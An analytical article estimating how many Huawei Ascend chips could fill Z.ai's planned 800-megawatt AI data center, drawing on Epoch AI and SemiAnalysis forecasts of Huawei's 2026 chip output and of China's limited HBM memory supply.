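Huawei's Horinger site is a good comparison for Abilene because Epoch AI estimated both. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, 2.6 times Horinger's 480 or so. These figures have wide error bars because Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

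Abilene also shows that a site can be finished and still partly empty. On July 28, eight days after Bloomberg's story about Z.ai, all eight buildings in Abilene had roofs, but only four, holding about 200,000 Nvidia chips, were confirmed to be running. The only chip count reported for Z.ai's site was at least 10,000.

xAI installed chips faster at Colossus 2, its site in Memphis. Builders began clearing land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by October. On September 25, 2026, Elon Musk put the total at 550,000 chips, according to State of AI Report's *Compute Index*. By late November, Epoch AI estimated 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which made Colossus 2 the largest AI data center it tracks by both measures.

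A full Z.ai site, with 800 megawatts of IT power, would rank fourth on that list by power, just behind Abilene, but would not make the top five by computing power. The fifth site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta, has 769,000 H100-equivalents on 636 megawatts, about two and a half times what average Ascend chips would provide on 800 megawatts.

Buyers with access to Nvidia's chips can fill a site of this size about a year after the first chips start running. Oracle, which owns the chips in Abilene, delivered 131,000 there in one quarter. At that pace, Z.ai could fill its site with Huawei's Ascend chips in about a year, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

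### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice the 800,000 it made in 2025. The 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's figures are 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, with less than 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The Abilene site has more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

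Epoch AI built its estimate for Huawei from the memory available for each chip:

| Chip | Output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung, stockpiled before US export controls |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

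Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM before the US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent, or 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used up about 122 million, including memory lost in failed assemblies. If a fifth of assemblies still fail, the remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 910Cs. The other 150,000 910Cs are possible because Huawei apparently used smuggled HBM in 2025, which saved part of the stockpile. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the volume from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

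The total is less speculative than the individual figures behind it. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, and the figure of 750,000 950PRs matches a production plan that Tom's Hardware reported.

Filling the site would take 533,000 of the 1.5 million chips, or 36 percent. No single type of chip with HBM could fill it this year. The site has room for 549,000 910Cs, but Huawei can make only about 430,000. It has room for 444,000 950DTs, and Huawei can make about 320,000. Huawei could fill the site with 950PRs, but only by giving Z.ai 86 percent of the 950PRs it makes.

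### Why memory is the limit

SemiAnalysis was much more optimistic about Huawei's supply of logic dies than about its supply of memory. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that the Ascend line needed at most 20,000. At the low yield assumed earlier for the 910C's large dies, each wafer gives about nine finished chips, so 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 2.2 million chips a year. Patel and colleagues assumed better yields and thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

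Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to have very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks that year, and a 910C needs eight, so domestic HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. This is close to Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. The two forecasts differ mainly on how long Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM lasts. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks it will last through 2026.

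Patel and colleagues also considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale serving and for reinforcement learning of leading models. Huawei then built the 950PR around such memory, and the chip now makes up half of Huawei's expected output. Z.ai would want chips with HBM for most training and decode. Huawei is likely to make only 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026, and 533,000 would be 71 percent of them.

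Supply won't improve quickly after 2026. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to be gone by then, and it takes about five months to turn a wafer of memory into a finished AI chip. CXMT is expanding its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei chips with Chinese HBM will provide only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, slightly more than Huawei's entire output this year. More smuggling, or more chips like the 950PR, would raise that figure.

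### Other buyers and other makers

Z.ai has strong competition for the best of these chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to order at least 160,000 950DTs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to install about 102,000 at Horinger and Wuhu. If Huawei delivered all of these from this year's output, fewer than 60,000 would be left for all other customers in China combined. Some deliveries will probably slip into 2027, which would leave more 950DTs for other buyers this year and fewer next year. Wuhu is also due to get about 200,000 950PRs, more than a quarter of the year's output.

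Other Chinese makers can supply only a limited number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's production of AI computing power. If that share holds in 2026, the other makers together will produce about 220,000 H100-equivalents, less than the 313,000 needed to fill the site. Even with Huawei's chips included, filling the site would take 28 percent of China's total output.

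The other makers also compete with Huawei for memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba make more of their own chips. Buying from Cambricon as well as Huawei would give Z.ai a second source of chips, but it would not increase China's supply of HBM. Logic dies are easier to get. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's investment in its own factories could free up capacity at SMIC for companies such as Cambricon.

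### How full the site could be

The next table assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip and an overhead of 1.25.

| Chips installed | Power | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19 MW | 2% |
| 50,000 | 94 MW | 9% |
| 100,000 | 188 MW | 19% |
| 200,000 | 375 MW | 38% |

The first row is the minimum reported for July. If Huawei makes half of its 2026 chips in the second half of the year and sends a tenth of those to this site, the site would gain 75,000 chips, for a total of 85,000, or 16 percent of a full site. A tenth is a generous share, about what DeepSeek's reported order would take of a full year's output.

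The more than 100,000 Chinese chips that Z.ai uses to serve its models give a similar upper estimate. Together they would fill about a fifth of the site, but it is unlikely that all of them are there.

Money also limits how quickly Z.ai can fill the site. At CloudMatrix prices, 200,000 chips would cost about $4.3 billion. ifeng reported that Z.ai had raised billions of dollars through its listing and a later share sale, and was on course for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Z.ai might be able to afford that many chips, but only by spending most of its cash on one site or sharing the cost with a landlord or cloud company.

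The site is therefore most likely between 5 and 20 percent full at the end of 2026, with roughly 25,000 to 100,000 chips. It could be emptier if deliveries after July went elsewhere. It would be very surprising if the site were more than 40 percent full, because Z.ai would need over a quarter of Huawei's output from the second half of the year, or large deliveries from several other makers.

Z.ai could fill the site with Huawei chips alone in about three and a half years if it got a tenth of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Getting a tenth of every other Chinese maker's output as well would shorten that to just under three years. Z.ai will probably use several suppliers if it wants to fill the site before 2029, but a larger share of Huawei's production would help more than any second supplier.
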